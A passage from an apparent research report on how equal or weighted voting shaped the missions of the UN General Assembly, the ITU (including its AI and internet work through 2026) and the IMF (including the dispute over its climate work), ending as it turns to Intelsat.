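The 1986 practice has not always been followed. In December 2007 the United States cast the only vote against the budget. *Defunding human rights*, an analysis by the International Service for Human Rights, reports that between 2018 and 2024 some states tried to use the Assembly's budget committee to cut off money for investigations that the Human Rights Council had ordered. None of these attempts succeeded. In these cases, the possibility of a vote protected existing work from a minority that wanted to end it.

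### How often the Assembly votes

Consensus is also common outside budget decisions. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, assembled a database of decisions on resolutions from 1946 to 2021 because older datasets left out texts that passed without a vote and many that failed. They found 5,430 recorded votes on resolutions and related motions, and 212 failed resolutions. Recorded votes became more numerous after the mid-1960s and peaked around the session that began in 1984. Failed resolutions became less common over time, as one would expect once a large and fairly united majority controlled which resolutions came to the floor.

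The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. In 2024, only 95 of 342 draft resolutions (28 percent) needed one, according to State Department figures reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. Researchers at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation warn that voting records therefore give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority and too little to areas of agreement.

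The General Assembly can adopt important texts without a vote. It did so with the declaration of May 1974 and the August 2025 resolution on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is listed in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025). Recorded votes can also take place when nearly all states agree. The department's list for the following session, *UN General Assembly, 80th session (2026)*, includes a vote of 150 to 1 on an International Coffee Day and one of 149 to 1 on arrangements for a meeting about road safety. One objecting state can force a vote in the Assembly but can't block the result, which is also why states have brought treaties there from forums where consensus had failed.

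### Equal votes or decolonisation?

Article 18 may not explain all of this, because the end of empire might have changed any world organisation, whatever its voting rule.

The 1960 roll call supports this rival view. Seventeen states joined the UN that year, and 16 of them voted for the declaration. Without them, it would still have passed by 73 votes to none. Among founding members alone, counting Egypt and Syria as the single seat they then shared, the result was 43 in favour, none against and 7 abstentions. The campaign also began without a majority. *‘With a minimum of bitterness’* (Ewing, 2022) describes how a group of only twelve Arab and Asian members used the UN to press for self-determination in the late 1940s.

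Even the economic charter of 1974 did not depend on the newest members' votes. States admitted since 1960 could have supplied at most 54 of the 120 votes in favour, so at least 66 older members supported it, and no more than five older members opposed it. This conclusion assumes that the older members would have voted the same way without the newcomers, but some may have voted as they did because the newcomers had made a winning coalition possible.

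The same votes would have produced a different result if they had been weighted by budget contributions. The United States, West Germany and Britain together paid more than a third of the regular budget in 1974, so they could have blocked anything that required a two-thirds majority, including funding for new programmes. Most of the newly independent states also joined the IMF, where the United States kept enough votes to block major changes on its own.

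A 1974 dispute over South Africa allows a more direct comparison, because two UN bodies with different rules considered much the same demand. Several African states and Iraq asked the Security Council to recommend expelling South Africa over apartheid, and *Membership* records that France, Britain and the United States vetoed the proposal. The Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, then ruled that South Africa's delegation could not take part in its work. Members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions. South Africa remained a UN member, but its delegation did not return to the Assembly until 1994, after the country's first democratic elections.

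## The International Telecommunication Union: from telegraphs to the internet and AI

Twenty European governments founded the International Telegraph Union, now the ITU, in Paris in 1865, eighty years before the UN. They wanted telegrams to cross borders without a clerk on one side having to write them out and hand them to a clerk on the other. The ITU now has 194 member states and works on satellites, cybersecurity and AI. Its members have equal votes, as in the UN General Assembly, but it began with one narrow technical task, so changes in its mission are easier to see.

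### The rules

The convention that governed the Union from 1875 until the 1930s gave each telegraph administration one vote, including those of colonies. A separate radio treaty of 1906 let one government hold up to six votes by counting its colonies, and traces of colonial voting survived into the 1970s. The early rule was therefore less equal than today's. It was also harder to use against a minority, because revisions took effect only after every government had approved them.

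Member states today have equal votes at the Plenipotentiary Conference, at world conferences and in study groups. Under the ITU Constitution, they choose their contribution from a scale of classes, but a large contributor can cut its payment by no more than 15 percent from one Plenipotentiary Conference to the next. As in the General Assembly, a state that owes two years' contributions loses its vote. Companies and other organisations can join as Sector Members, which help adopt technical recommendations but have no vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference.

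The Convention is a second treaty that sets out how the Union's organs work. Amending it takes more than half of all accredited delegations with the right to vote, a threshold between the simple majority for resolutions and the two thirds for the Constitution. If 179 delegations attend and all have the right to vote, it takes 120 votes to amend the Constitution and 90 to amend the Convention. If 40 of them abstain on a resolution, 70 votes are enough to pass it. Because resolutions need fewer votes, the Union's programme could change while its charter stayed the same.

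The Union also has two sets of binding rules, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations. A conference can revise them by majority vote, but a revision binds only the states that consent to it. A state that signs normally applies the new text provisionally, and it counts as having consented if it stays silent for three years after the text takes effect. A state can also sign with a reservation.

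Delegates usually settle policy by consensus, partly because a rule against radio interference does little good if a neighboring country ignores it. But the ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* allow a decision "if necessary by a vote". Before a vote, two delegations can demand a roll call and five can demand a secret ballot. Elections of officials always use a secret ballot.

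### From the telegraph to the UN

A conference in Berlin added rules for the telephone in 1885. The Marconi company was refusing to exchange radio messages with ships that used rival equipment, so in 1906 governments signed a separate radio convention that required ship and shore stations to accept each other's messages whatever system they used. The Union's office in Bern did the paperwork for both the telegraph and radio treaties. In Madrid in 1932 the members merged the two treaties and renamed the organisation the International Telecommunication Union.

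The founders made these changes for their own reasons and were not forced into them by a bloc of new members. European governments that ran telegraph networks soon ran telephone exchanges and radio stations too, and they needed common rules for all of them. The Madrid treaty defined telecommunication broadly enough to include signs, writing, images and sounds sent by wire, radio or other means, and later versions have kept the definition broad.

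The Atlantic City conference of 1947 made the ITU a specialised agency of the UN. It also created a council to run the Union between conferences and a board to register radio frequencies. The link with the UN affected the ITU's mission by making it easier for newly independent countries to join, since any UN member could now do so without a vote on its admission. It also brought in development money. From 1952 the ITU took part in the UN's technical assistance programme, so its staff were advising ministries and training engineers in poor countries thirty years before its charter listed this as a purpose.

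### Development becomes a purpose

By 1982 the Union had more than 150 members, most of them developing countries. That year the members met in Nairobi for the first Plenipotentiary Conference held in Africa. They added technical assistance for developing countries to the Union's purposes and allowed the Union to pay for it from its own budget. A commission set up at the conference, led by the British diplomat Donald Maitland, reported in 1985 that Tokyo had more telephones than the whole of Africa.

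Until the 1990s each Plenipotentiary Conference replaced the entire convention, and a simple majority could adopt the new text. The newcomers therefore needed only a majority, not two thirds of the delegations, to change the charter as well as the programme of work.

The ITU still had no permanent organ for development. Its *International Telecommunications Convention*, one of the treaties that preceded the present Constitution, lists four permanent organs: a secretariat, a board for radio frequencies and two technical committees. Members agreed to create a development bureau at Nice in 1989. In December 1992 they reorganised the Union into three Sectors, for radio, standards and development, under a new Constitution and Convention. The Convention (ITU 1992) came into force in July 1994.

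The 1992 reform also promised faster standard-setting, which industrial countries wanted because regional standards bodies were overtaking the Union. Each side got something, so the reform was probably more a bargain than a defeat for the rich countries. But it also made the Constitution harder for either side to change, because amendments now needed a two-thirds majority. Developing countries had added aid to the charter when that took a simple majority, and removing the aid provision now requires two thirds, including many of the countries that receive aid.

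But equal votes don't give these countries control of the money. According to the ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026), the development bureau carried out or supported 106 projects worth 79.7 million Swiss francs in 2025, and most of the new funding came from outside partners.

### The internet by resolution

The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) dates the Union's expansion into internet work from the 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference in Minneapolis. The Internet Society is a non-profit organisation that wants the internet's technical bodies to stay independent of governments, so it is a party to the dispute. At the 1998 conference, members adopted Resolution 101, on networks that use the Internet Protocol, and Resolution 102, on domain names and addresses. They added resolutions on cybersecurity and domain names in non-Latin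 scripts in 2002, on child protection online and the move to a newer version of the Internet Protocol in 2010, and on services that compete with telephone companies, such as messaging apps, in 2018.

The ITU also led the preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005. Governments then asked the ITU to coordinate follow-up work on cybersecurity.

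None of this required a change to the ITU's stated purposes. The marginal notes in the ITU Constitution show that members last amended the article on purposes in 1998, mainly to give companies a larger role and to expand development assistance. They last amended any part of the Constitution in 2010. Delegates could fit internet work under the broad definition of telecommunication and the loosely worded purpose that members added in 1992. Members authorised the change to include development aid by writing it into the treaty. The turn to internet policy is closer to mission drift, although a defender of the ITU could reasonably call it the same mission applied to a new network.

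Most of these resolutions ask for studies, training or cooperation with other bodies, so a state that dislikes one can often accept it at little risk after weakening a few verbs. Agreeing to a treaty is more serious, as the members found in Dubai.

### The Dubai treaty conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations, which date from 1988, cover how telephone companies carry international traffic and divide the revenue. National monopolies dominated that business at the time. By 2012 many countries had private competitors, calls were moving to the internet, and operators in developing countries were losing the fees they had earned on incoming calls. Members agreed to hold a World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai that December to revise the regulations.

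Governments disagreed sharply about the purpose of the revision. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to recognise states' rights over internet names, numbers and addresses. European telephone companies had argued that content providers should pay for the traffic they send. The United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's Secretary-General, promised beforehand that the conference would follow the Union's tradition and decide by consensus, without votes.

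Russia and its partners withdrew their boldest proposal during the second week. The milder draft that remained said that the regulations did not cover the content of communications. It had new articles on network security and on unsolicited bulk messages, which opponents feared governments would use to justify filtering. A separate, non-binding resolution said that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance and invited members to discuss the subject at the ITU.

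In the early hours of 13 December, the chairman asked delegations to raise their nameplates so he could gauge support for this resolution. He announced that the majority supported it. When Spain asked whether that had been a vote, he said it had not.

That evening, African states asked for a line in the preamble recognising every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under sanctions had an obvious interest in such a right. After a long argument, Iran called for a vote, and the line passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then said it could not sign the treaty. Britain, Canada and others said the same or asked for time to consult their capitals.

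The next day, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so, including Russia, China, Brazil and most African and Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, Australia and every member of the European Union, but also India and Kenya, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

A higher threshold might have prevented the split. The African proposal's 77 votes were 70 percent of the votes cast for and against it, but only 53 percent of the 144 delegations. Under the rule for amending the Constitution, it would have needed 96 votes. If signatures are a fair guide to support, the whole treaty would also have fallen short, by seven votes. The majority would then have had to bargain further or keep the 1988 text.

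The new regulations took effect in January 2015, but only among the states that accepted them. The rest still apply the 1988 version, including in their dealings with states that have accepted the new one. Commercial contracts cover most international traffic, and it's hard to identify a practical change that the 2012 text caused. Members have since convened a series of expert groups under Resolution 146, which governs reviews of the regulations, to consider what to do about the two versions, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

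The majority won its vote, but the outvoted states kept their old obligations and lost almost nothing. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts roughly this outcome when nobody can enforce a majority decision.

### AI

The secretariat acted first on AI, holding its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. Technical groups began work on machine learning in telephone networks at about the same time. Some members proposed a resolution on AI at the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, but the conference could not agree on one. Members did not give the Union a general mandate on AI until 2022, when they adopted Resolution 214 in Bucharest. They also adopted five other new resolutions and changed 56 existing ones. The standards and development conferences passed their own AI resolutions in 2024 and 2025.

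The title of Resolution 214 ties AI to telecommunications and information technology, but the ITU's work goes well beyond those fields. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists projects on farming advice in Lesotho, AI in health care and food systems, and school clubs in five African countries where children learn AI and robotics. It reports more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. The ITU also shares the secretariat of two processes that the General Assembly created, the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

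In 2025 the Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ordered an inventory of the Union's AI work. Staff found more than 100 activities and judged which to expand, keep or close. When the results were reported in 2026, the Council, the 48-state body that oversees the Union between conferences, was asked only to "note" them, though the secretariat separately requested more money for AI. Staff had considerable freedom in deciding how to carry out the general mandate that members set.

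### Doha, November 2026

The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended. Proposals submitted to the conference covered networks that use the Internet Protocol, the security of the domain name system (DNS), internet addresses and other identifiers, and who should pay when networks connect.

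Members disagreed again over Resolution 146. Some wanted to reopen negotiations on the telecommunication regulations, and others wanted to end the reviews. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a group of African countries filed an amendment to the resolution on 7 November, two days before the meeting opened and nearly three weeks after the normal deadline. By then, an expert group had completed another review.

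The Council of the EU, in *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026), had already rejected a new treaty conference and any extensive revision of the regulations. It also opposed raising the unit on which members' contributions are based, even to cover inflation. The Internet Society agreed on the treaty. It also opposed making cybersecurity a priority of the strategic plan or letting governments require content companies to pay for traffic.

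Under the General Rules, a state that wants another treaty conference has to propose it to the Plenipotentiary Conference, which can approve it by an ordinary majority. The states in favour therefore did not need the Europeans' consent to call a conference, only to produce a treaty that Europe would follow.

The outcome of the dispute, including what happened to Resolution 146 and the wording of any change to Resolution 214, is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricted them to authorised users, and according to CircleID, the closing announcement does not cover how members settled these proposals. A decision to call a new treaty conference would have been major news, so its absence from the announced results suggests, but does not confirm, that members did not make one.

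*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) outlines the conference's results on AI: secure and interoperable uses, support for international standards, and help for developing countries that lack the skills to benefit from the technology. The conference chairman said that members had reached their strategic decisions by consensus. Members also adopted a resolution on lunar exploration, which *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes as the Union's first. The resolution deals with radio frequencies and orbits, so it extends the ITU's oldest surviving radio task to the Moon without giving the Union a new kind of work.

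Of the 179 states present, 158 signed the Final Acts. The other 21 did not necessarily object, since delegations can sign only with their governments' authorization. There is no public sign of a walkout like the one in Dubai.

The members did vote on who should lead the Union. Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that Bogdan-Martin received 164 of 173 votes. Her first election, in 2022, was a better test of what members wanted. She was the American candidate and favoured leaving the internet's existing institutions in place, while her Russian opponent came from a government that wanted a larger role for states. She won by 139 votes to 25 in a secret ballot, so many developing countries must have supported her. Candidates' records and personal campaigns also matter in these elections, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that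 a majority of members wanted to use their equal votes to take over the internet.

### Why the mission widened

| Date | New work | How members approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | Telephone | New rules under the telegraph treaty |
| 1906 and 1932 | Radio | Separate treaty, later merged with the telegraph treaty |
| 1947 | Role as a UN agency | New convention and an agreement with the UN |
| 1982 | Development aid as a purpose | New convention |
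| 1992 | Development as a full Sector | New Constitution and Convention |
| 1998 onwards | Internet policy and cybersecurity | Resolutions |
| 2022 | AI | Resolution, five years after the first summit |
| 2026 | Lunar communications | Resolution |

Equal votes explain development aid better than they explain anything else in the table. Aid became one of the Union's purposes after developing countries, which wanted it, had become the majority. Some aid would probably have come even with a different voting rule. UN money was already paying for it in 1952, and the World Bank, where rich countries hold most of the votes, also lent poor countries money for telephone networks. The equal vote helped turn aid from a side activity into one of the Union's three Sectors.

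Technological change better explains the ITU's move into telephones and radio, and part of its internet work. Voice calls and web pages now travel over the same cables, so an organisation that sets standards for one can hardly ignore the other. Standards bodies with quite different voting rules have also taken up AI. The IEEE, an engineers' association in which states have no votes, began a large project on AI ethics in 2016, a year before the ITU's first AI for Good summit. But shared cables don't explain why so many governments wanted the ITU to take up domain names, which another organisation already managed. They wanted a forum where governments decide and each has a vote.

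If the ITU had weighted votes by contributions, the 2012 text would probably have failed, because the states that refused to sign it in Dubai included the largest contributors. Several internet resolutions would have been weaker or absent. The AI work would probably have gone ahead, since the European Union supports the AI for Good summits and Japan pays for some of the training. On this comparison, the voting rule mattered most where members disagreed about whether governments should have more control.

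Staff ambition is a plausible explanation for the ITU's work on AI, and it was also evident in the ITU's earlier involvement with the internet. In 1997 the Secretary-General backed a private plan to reorganise domain names and hosted the signing of the agreement in Geneva. The US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, complained in a cable that the secretariat had acted without authority from member governments. The plan collapsed when the US government, which controlled the domain name system, chose a different one. Staff could back the plan without a vote, but they couldn't carry it out against US opposition. No government with similar control blocked the AI work, and members approved it afterwards. Staff don't control all of that work, however. Much of the output consists of technical standards, which governments and companies write in study groups.

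The search for relevance is harder to separate from staff ambition. The Union's old business of dividing telephone revenue has shrunk, and newer bodies write many of the standards that networks use, so the secretariat has a reason to find new work and tell members about it. Its AI report mentions "creating viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility", and its four-year report describes the ITU as "the UN agency for digital technologies". This language shows what the secretariat wants the ITU to be, but it is weaker evidence of why about 190 governments agreed. Many had their own reasons, including free training and a seat in discussions that rich countries and their companies would otherwise hold alone.

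The equal vote seems to have made the ITU more open to new work that poorer members wanted, but much of the work itself came from technology and staff, so no single cause explains all of it.

### What stayed outside

The ITU has never gained control of the internet's core. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names and the top level of the address system. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join, writes the main protocols. ICANN worked under a contract with the American government from 1998 to 2016. When the contract ended, responsibility passed to ICANN's community of companies, engineers, users and governments, and the ITU received none of it.

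States that wanted to change how the internet is governed have tried several routes. The 2005 session of the World Summit kept the existing institutions as they were and created the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses policy but does not make decisions. From 2019 the Chinese company Huawei promoted a new design for internet protocols, called New IP, in the ITU's study groups, but it did not become an ITU standard. Developing countries have a longer record of using their majority in the General Assembly than in the ITU, but in 2025 the Assembly made the Forum permanent and reaffirmed that companies, engineers and civil society should share in governing the internet.

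Equal votes at the ITU could not give governments control of the internet, because the network depends on voluntary adoption. Governments can agree there that they should manage domain names, but browsers will still find websites through the directory that ICANN coordinates unless network operators change their settings.

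## Votes weighted by money or use: the IMF and Intelsat

In the General Assembly and the ITU, states that pay little can outvote those that pay most of the bills. The founders of the IMF and Intelsat prevented this by tying votes to money or use. The IMF has kept nearly the same article on purposes since 1944, although its work has changed several times. Governments set up Intelsat, a satellite network, in 1964, and it became a private company in 2001. Some writers would use it as a model for advanced AI.

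### How IMF members get their votes

Each IMF member currently has about 1,450 basic votes, plus votes based on its quota. Tuvalu has the smallest quota and gets only 25 votes from it, so nearly all its votes are basic votes. The United States gets about 830,000 votes from its quota, so the basic votes add almost nothing to its total.

| Member | Share of quotas (%) | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
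| United States | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| China | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| France | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Italy | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Together with Russia, these members hold just over half the votes, so nine of the Fund's 191 members could pass an ordinary decision if they agreed.

Members negotiate their quotas, using a formula as a guide. Since 2008 the formula has set a country's calculated share in proportion to

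$$(0.50\,Y + 0.30\,O + 0.15\,V + 0.05\,R)^{0.95}$$

Each letter stands for the country's share of a world total. As Forethought explains, $Y$ is GDP, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity. $O$ is the sum of the country's current payments to and receipts from other countries, $V$ measures how much its receipts and capital flows vary, and $R$ is its reserves. The exponent narrows the gap between large and small countries, so a country 200 times as large as another on these measures gets a calculated quota about 153 times as large.

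On recent data the formula would roughly double China's quota share. It would put the American quota share at about 15 percent, and the American vote share slightly below that, because the basic votes dilute large quotas. The United States has not accepted this. In *Statement by Mr. Bessent*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (2026) said that quotas should reflect members' positions in the world economy but that any realignment needs a new formula first. Members agreed to the latest quota increase in 2023, but Congress had still not approved it in April 2026. It raises every quota by half, so it leaves the shares unchanged.

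### What 15 percent of the votes can stop

The United States holds 16.5 percent of the votes, so if every other member votes to change quotas, the proposal gets 83.5 percent, just short of the 85 percent it needs. The threshold is a share of all votes, whether or not members cast them, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Other members can block a change only as a group. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS countries, together have about 14.1 percent of the vote, just short of what they would need. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS in 2024 and 2025, they have nearly 17 percent, enough to do so. To block decisions that need 70 percent, the United States needs allies, and Japan, Germany and France would be enough.

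The American veto has survived because members raised the threshold as the American share fell. The United States had about 28 percent of the votes under the 1944 quotas, when changing a quota or amending the Articles took 80 percent. Members raised the threshold for quotas to 85 percent in 1969, partly because the six countries of the European Economic Community wanted a joint veto. They raised the threshold for amendments to 85 percent in 1978, when the American share was close to 20 percent. If it had stayed at 80 percent, the United States would soon have lost its veto over changes to the Articles.

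A veto can also delay changes supported by the government that holds it. In 2010 members agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The Obama administration had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

The veto is only part of American voting power. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), Dennis Leech calculated members' Banzhaf indices, which measure how often each member's vote is decisive. The United States then held about 17 percent of the votes, but its index for ordinary decisions by simple majority was well above that, at the expense of every other member. An approximate calculation from the present votes puts its index at about 24 percent. If the other 190 members vote independently, they often divide evenly enough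 for the American vote to settle the result. For decisions that need 85 percent of the votes, Leech found that American power was below its vote share, as was the power of the largest founder in the cable body.

These figures should be read with some caution because Japan and the European members do not vote independently of the United States, and the Executive Board seldom votes.

### From fixed exchange rates to debt crises

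The Fund's first job was to police fixed exchange rates. Each member declared a value for its currency in gold or dollars and needed the Fund's agreement for any large change. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold. He did not ask the Fund, and no voting threshold could have stopped him. By March 1973 the main currencies were floating, in breach of the Articles.

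France wanted to return to fixed exchange rates and the United States did not. The two governments settled the matter between themselves in 1975, and the other members accepted their text, which became the Second Amendment and took effect in April 1978. It lets members choose almost any exchange arrangement and requires the Fund to exercise "firm surveillance" over their exchange-rate policies. A general return to fixed rates would need 85 percent of the votes.

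With about a fifth of the votes, the United States could not have imposed floating rates on the other members by vote. Rates floated first, in breach of the rules, and the members voted to authorise the change afterwards. Once rates were floating, the US veto protected the new arrangement, much as a high threshold in the cable body makes a change hard to reverse.

The move into crisis lending had no such turning point. The original Articles say little about conditions on loans. The Board developed these conditions in the 1950s, under American pressure, and members wrote them into the Articles in 1969. Britain and Italy were still borrowing in the 1970s, but no G7 country has taken a conditional loan since. The members with the most votes stopped expecting to live under the conditions they approved. The founders designed a fund from which any member might borrow, and it became one through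 which rich members lent to poorer ones, even though the voting rule had not changed.

After Mexico ran out of dollars in August 1982, the Managing Director, Jacques de Larosière, told the country's commercial lenders that he would not recommend a Fund loan to the Board until they promised about $5 billion in new money. The Articles gave him no authority over private banks, but he controlled what went to the Board. The banks paid, and the Fund became the organiser of debt rescues.

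Loan conditions then spread from budgets and money supply to the structure of economies. US Treasury Secretary James Baker called for structural reforms in 1985, and the Board created special facilities for poor countries in 1986 and 1987. Staff wrote most of the detail. In the mid-1980s a typical programme had two or three structural conditions a year, and by the late 1990s it had more than a dozen. Indonesia's programme of January 1998 required an end to a clove monopoly.

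In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that powerful states accept fewer votes than their power justifies because they can intervene informally when their vital interests are at stake. Weaker states tolerate these interventions, as long as they stay exceptional, because the powerful states might otherwise abandon the institution. At the IMF, staff and management negotiate a loan before the Board sees it, and the Board almost never rejects one. The US Treasury can therefore influence a loan more through a telephone call during the negotiations than through its votes at the end.

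Stone tested this in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008) with data on loan conditions from 1992 to 2002. He found that American influence narrowed the conditions, but only for countries that were important to the United States and vulnerable enough to ask for its help. For ordinary borrowers, staff had wide discretion and adjusted the conditions to local politics. If he is right, the United States got friendly countries out of some structural conditions but did not write most of them.

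Individual cases are less consistent. In 1995 the United States pushed through a loan of almost $18 billion to Mexico. Several European directors abstained, but their abstentions could not block the loan because ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. During Korea's negotiations in 1997, a senior Treasury official flew to Seoul, and American influence added conditions to the programme, including an opening of financial markets that American firms had long wanted.

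### Climate and gender

Christine Lagarde, Managing Director from 2011 to 2019, began speaking about women's employment and commissioning research on it, and the Board approved a gender strategy in 2022. Climate work grew larger, and its history is better documented. *The Fund's Approach to Climate-Related Issues*, part of a 2026 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, credits the Managing Directors with an instrumental role before and after the 2021 climate strategy, and also describes growing demand from members.

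The IMF took up climate work through a series of reinterpretations, without amending its Articles, which do not mention climate. In 2012 the Board decided that surveillance should cover any policy that can significantly influence a country's balance of payments or domestic stability, a test that staff call "macrocriticality". In a 2021 review, the IMF extended the time horizon beyond the usual one to five years and said that rising temperatures could affect economic sustainability. In July 2021 the Board endorsed a strategy for regular climate work.

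Directors were more careful with money. Citrin and Rollins (2026) found in *The IMF's Climate Change Work* that staff had asked for the equivalent of 95 full-time posts from the Fund's own budget and that the final budget paid for about 70. The money came from a 6 percent budget increase over three years, which also covered gender and inclusion, digital money, fragile states and financial surveillance. Departments exceeded the Board's limit for two years, overspending their climate allocation by almost 50 percent in the first, before spending came closer to budget. Climate work reached 4.3 percent of Fund-financed spending in the 2024 financial year, a noticeable but small share.

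The larger innovation was the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which the Board created in 2022 to lend to countries facing long-term problems such as climate change. Members contribute voluntarily, mostly by passing on SDRs they do not need, and bear the financial risk. By the end of 2025 the Board had approved 26 arrangements. The loans run for 20 years, whereas under the Articles the Fund's resources are to be made "temporarily available". Such loans are closer to mission drift than analysing how a hurricane would affect a small country's budget, which plausibly falls within the founding mission. The Board kept them in a separate trust partly to get around that objection.

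The United States could have made all this harder. Most of the SDRs for the Trust came from a $650 billion allocation in August 2021, and an allocation needs 85 percent of the votes. The first Trump administration opposed an allocation in 2020. The Biden administration supported the 2021 allocation and also wanted the Fund to do more on climate. Management and borrowers began the expansion, but it went furthest when the United States, the largest shareholder, approved.

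### The dispute over "mission creep"

The American position changed with the next election. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* reports an April 2025 speech in which Bessent accused the Fund of devoting "disproportionate time and resources" to climate change, gender and social issues. He promised to use American influence to push both institutions back to their core work. In April 2026 Bessent repeated the charge and said the Fund "must drop these extraneous items".

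Part of the complaint predated his administration. In 2023, Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official under President Biden, warned against letting other problems pull the Fund away from economic surveillance, as the Center for Global Development noted in *The Trump Administration's IMF Policy Agenda*. Both administrations also wanted the Fund to say more about China's excess capacity.

The Fund's language changed almost at once. Kristalina Georgieva, its Managing Director since 2019, did not say "climate" in her speech opening the spring meetings of 2025. The Bretton Woods Project's *Future of IMF's climate work uncertain, as climate crisis intensifies* reports that she told a press conference during those meetings that the Fund had no climate experts. Citrin and Rollins count 52 external climate-related hires in the three financial years to April 2025. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office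 found 173 references to climate issues in the Managing Director's policy agendas from 2020 to 2025, only nine of them in 2025.

In June 2025, IMF management told departments to streamline their work, and in October it merged the climate policy division into a unit that also handles AI, labour and demographic issues. Staff told the evaluators about significant budget cuts, and some said they censored themselves on climate initiatives, even in talks with governments about possible loans.

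Supporters of the retreat treat it as a success for American pressure. *The US Is Sending the Right Message to the World Bank* (2026), a *National Interest* article reposted on QOSHE, welcomes the lower emphasis on climate and the Fund's call for China to raise domestic consumption. Critics largely agree about the cause. Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, sees a chilling effect and warns that following the largest shareholder could deepen the Fund's crisis of legitimacy. This agreement between opponents is useful evidence that American pressure drove the retreat, though both sides have reasons to make American influence look strong.

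Some of the decline might have happened anyway. The three-year budget increase ended in April 2025, and Citrin and Rollins report that demand had started to subside. Climate spending had already fallen from $63.8 million to $61.9 million in the financial year that ended a week after Bessent's speech. But a planned levelling-off of the budget does not explain the self-censorship or why speeches suddenly stopped mentioning climate.

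The balance of votes does not explain it either. Most of the governments that the evaluators consulted wanted at least as much climate work as in the previous five years. Those that wanted less held about a third of quota shares, enough to block an 85 percent decision but not to win an ordinary vote. When the Board discussed the evaluation on 27 May 2026, "a few" directors thought that the strategy might have crowded out core work, while "most" wanted sustained support for the strategy, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026). By IMF convention, "a few" means two to four directors and "most" means at least fifteen, regardless of how many votes each casts. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) interprets the discussion as broad support at a politically sensitive time.

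In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2026), Georgieva took a position that both sides could accept, saying that the Fund deals with climate to the extent that it matters for its members' economies and finances. She also warned that most of the evaluators' recommendations could have a significant cost, although the evaluators had called them largely budget neutral. The campaign group Recourse complained in its response, *IMF Board evaluates its own climate work* (2026), that the Fund's work was already falling short, with loans that do not align with the Paris Agreement and programmes that sped up fossil fuel expansion.

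The lending has continued. On 28 September, the IMF (2026) announced that the Board had completed the first review of Liberia's Resilience and Sustainability arrangement. McIntire (2026) reports in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* that the Board had concluded its reviews of surveillance and loan conditions earlier that month. In October, Bessent said that the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics" through these policy reviews (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). But he named financing through the Trust as an example of lower-value work that should make way for new priorities.

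His demands would also expand some of the Fund's work. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that he called for closer scrutiny of exchange rates and of "non-market policies and practices". Such scrutiny is close to the Fund's founding mission, but it also suits a government in a trade dispute with China. The Center for Global Development asked whether Washington would accept equally frank scrutiny of American budget deficits, which contribute to the imbalances Washington complains about.

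The model of the cable body predicted that a member with a blocking share could prevent a change of mission alone but would need others to make one. At the IMF, the United States did not use its veto to stop the climate work, and it has not needed a winning vote to shrink it. Stone's account fits better, although he expects interventions to be exceptional, and this one is a standing demand about the whole programme of work. Such influence also means that an election in one country can change the direction of a body with 191 members.

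### Intelsat's voting rule

In the early 1960s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch communications satellites. Forethought notes that the United States could have built a system alone but gave up some control for the public relations benefits of an international one. In 1964, the United States and its partners signed interim agreements. Each country's telephone operator or chosen company invested in the satellites. Its votes matched its investment, which reflected expected use.

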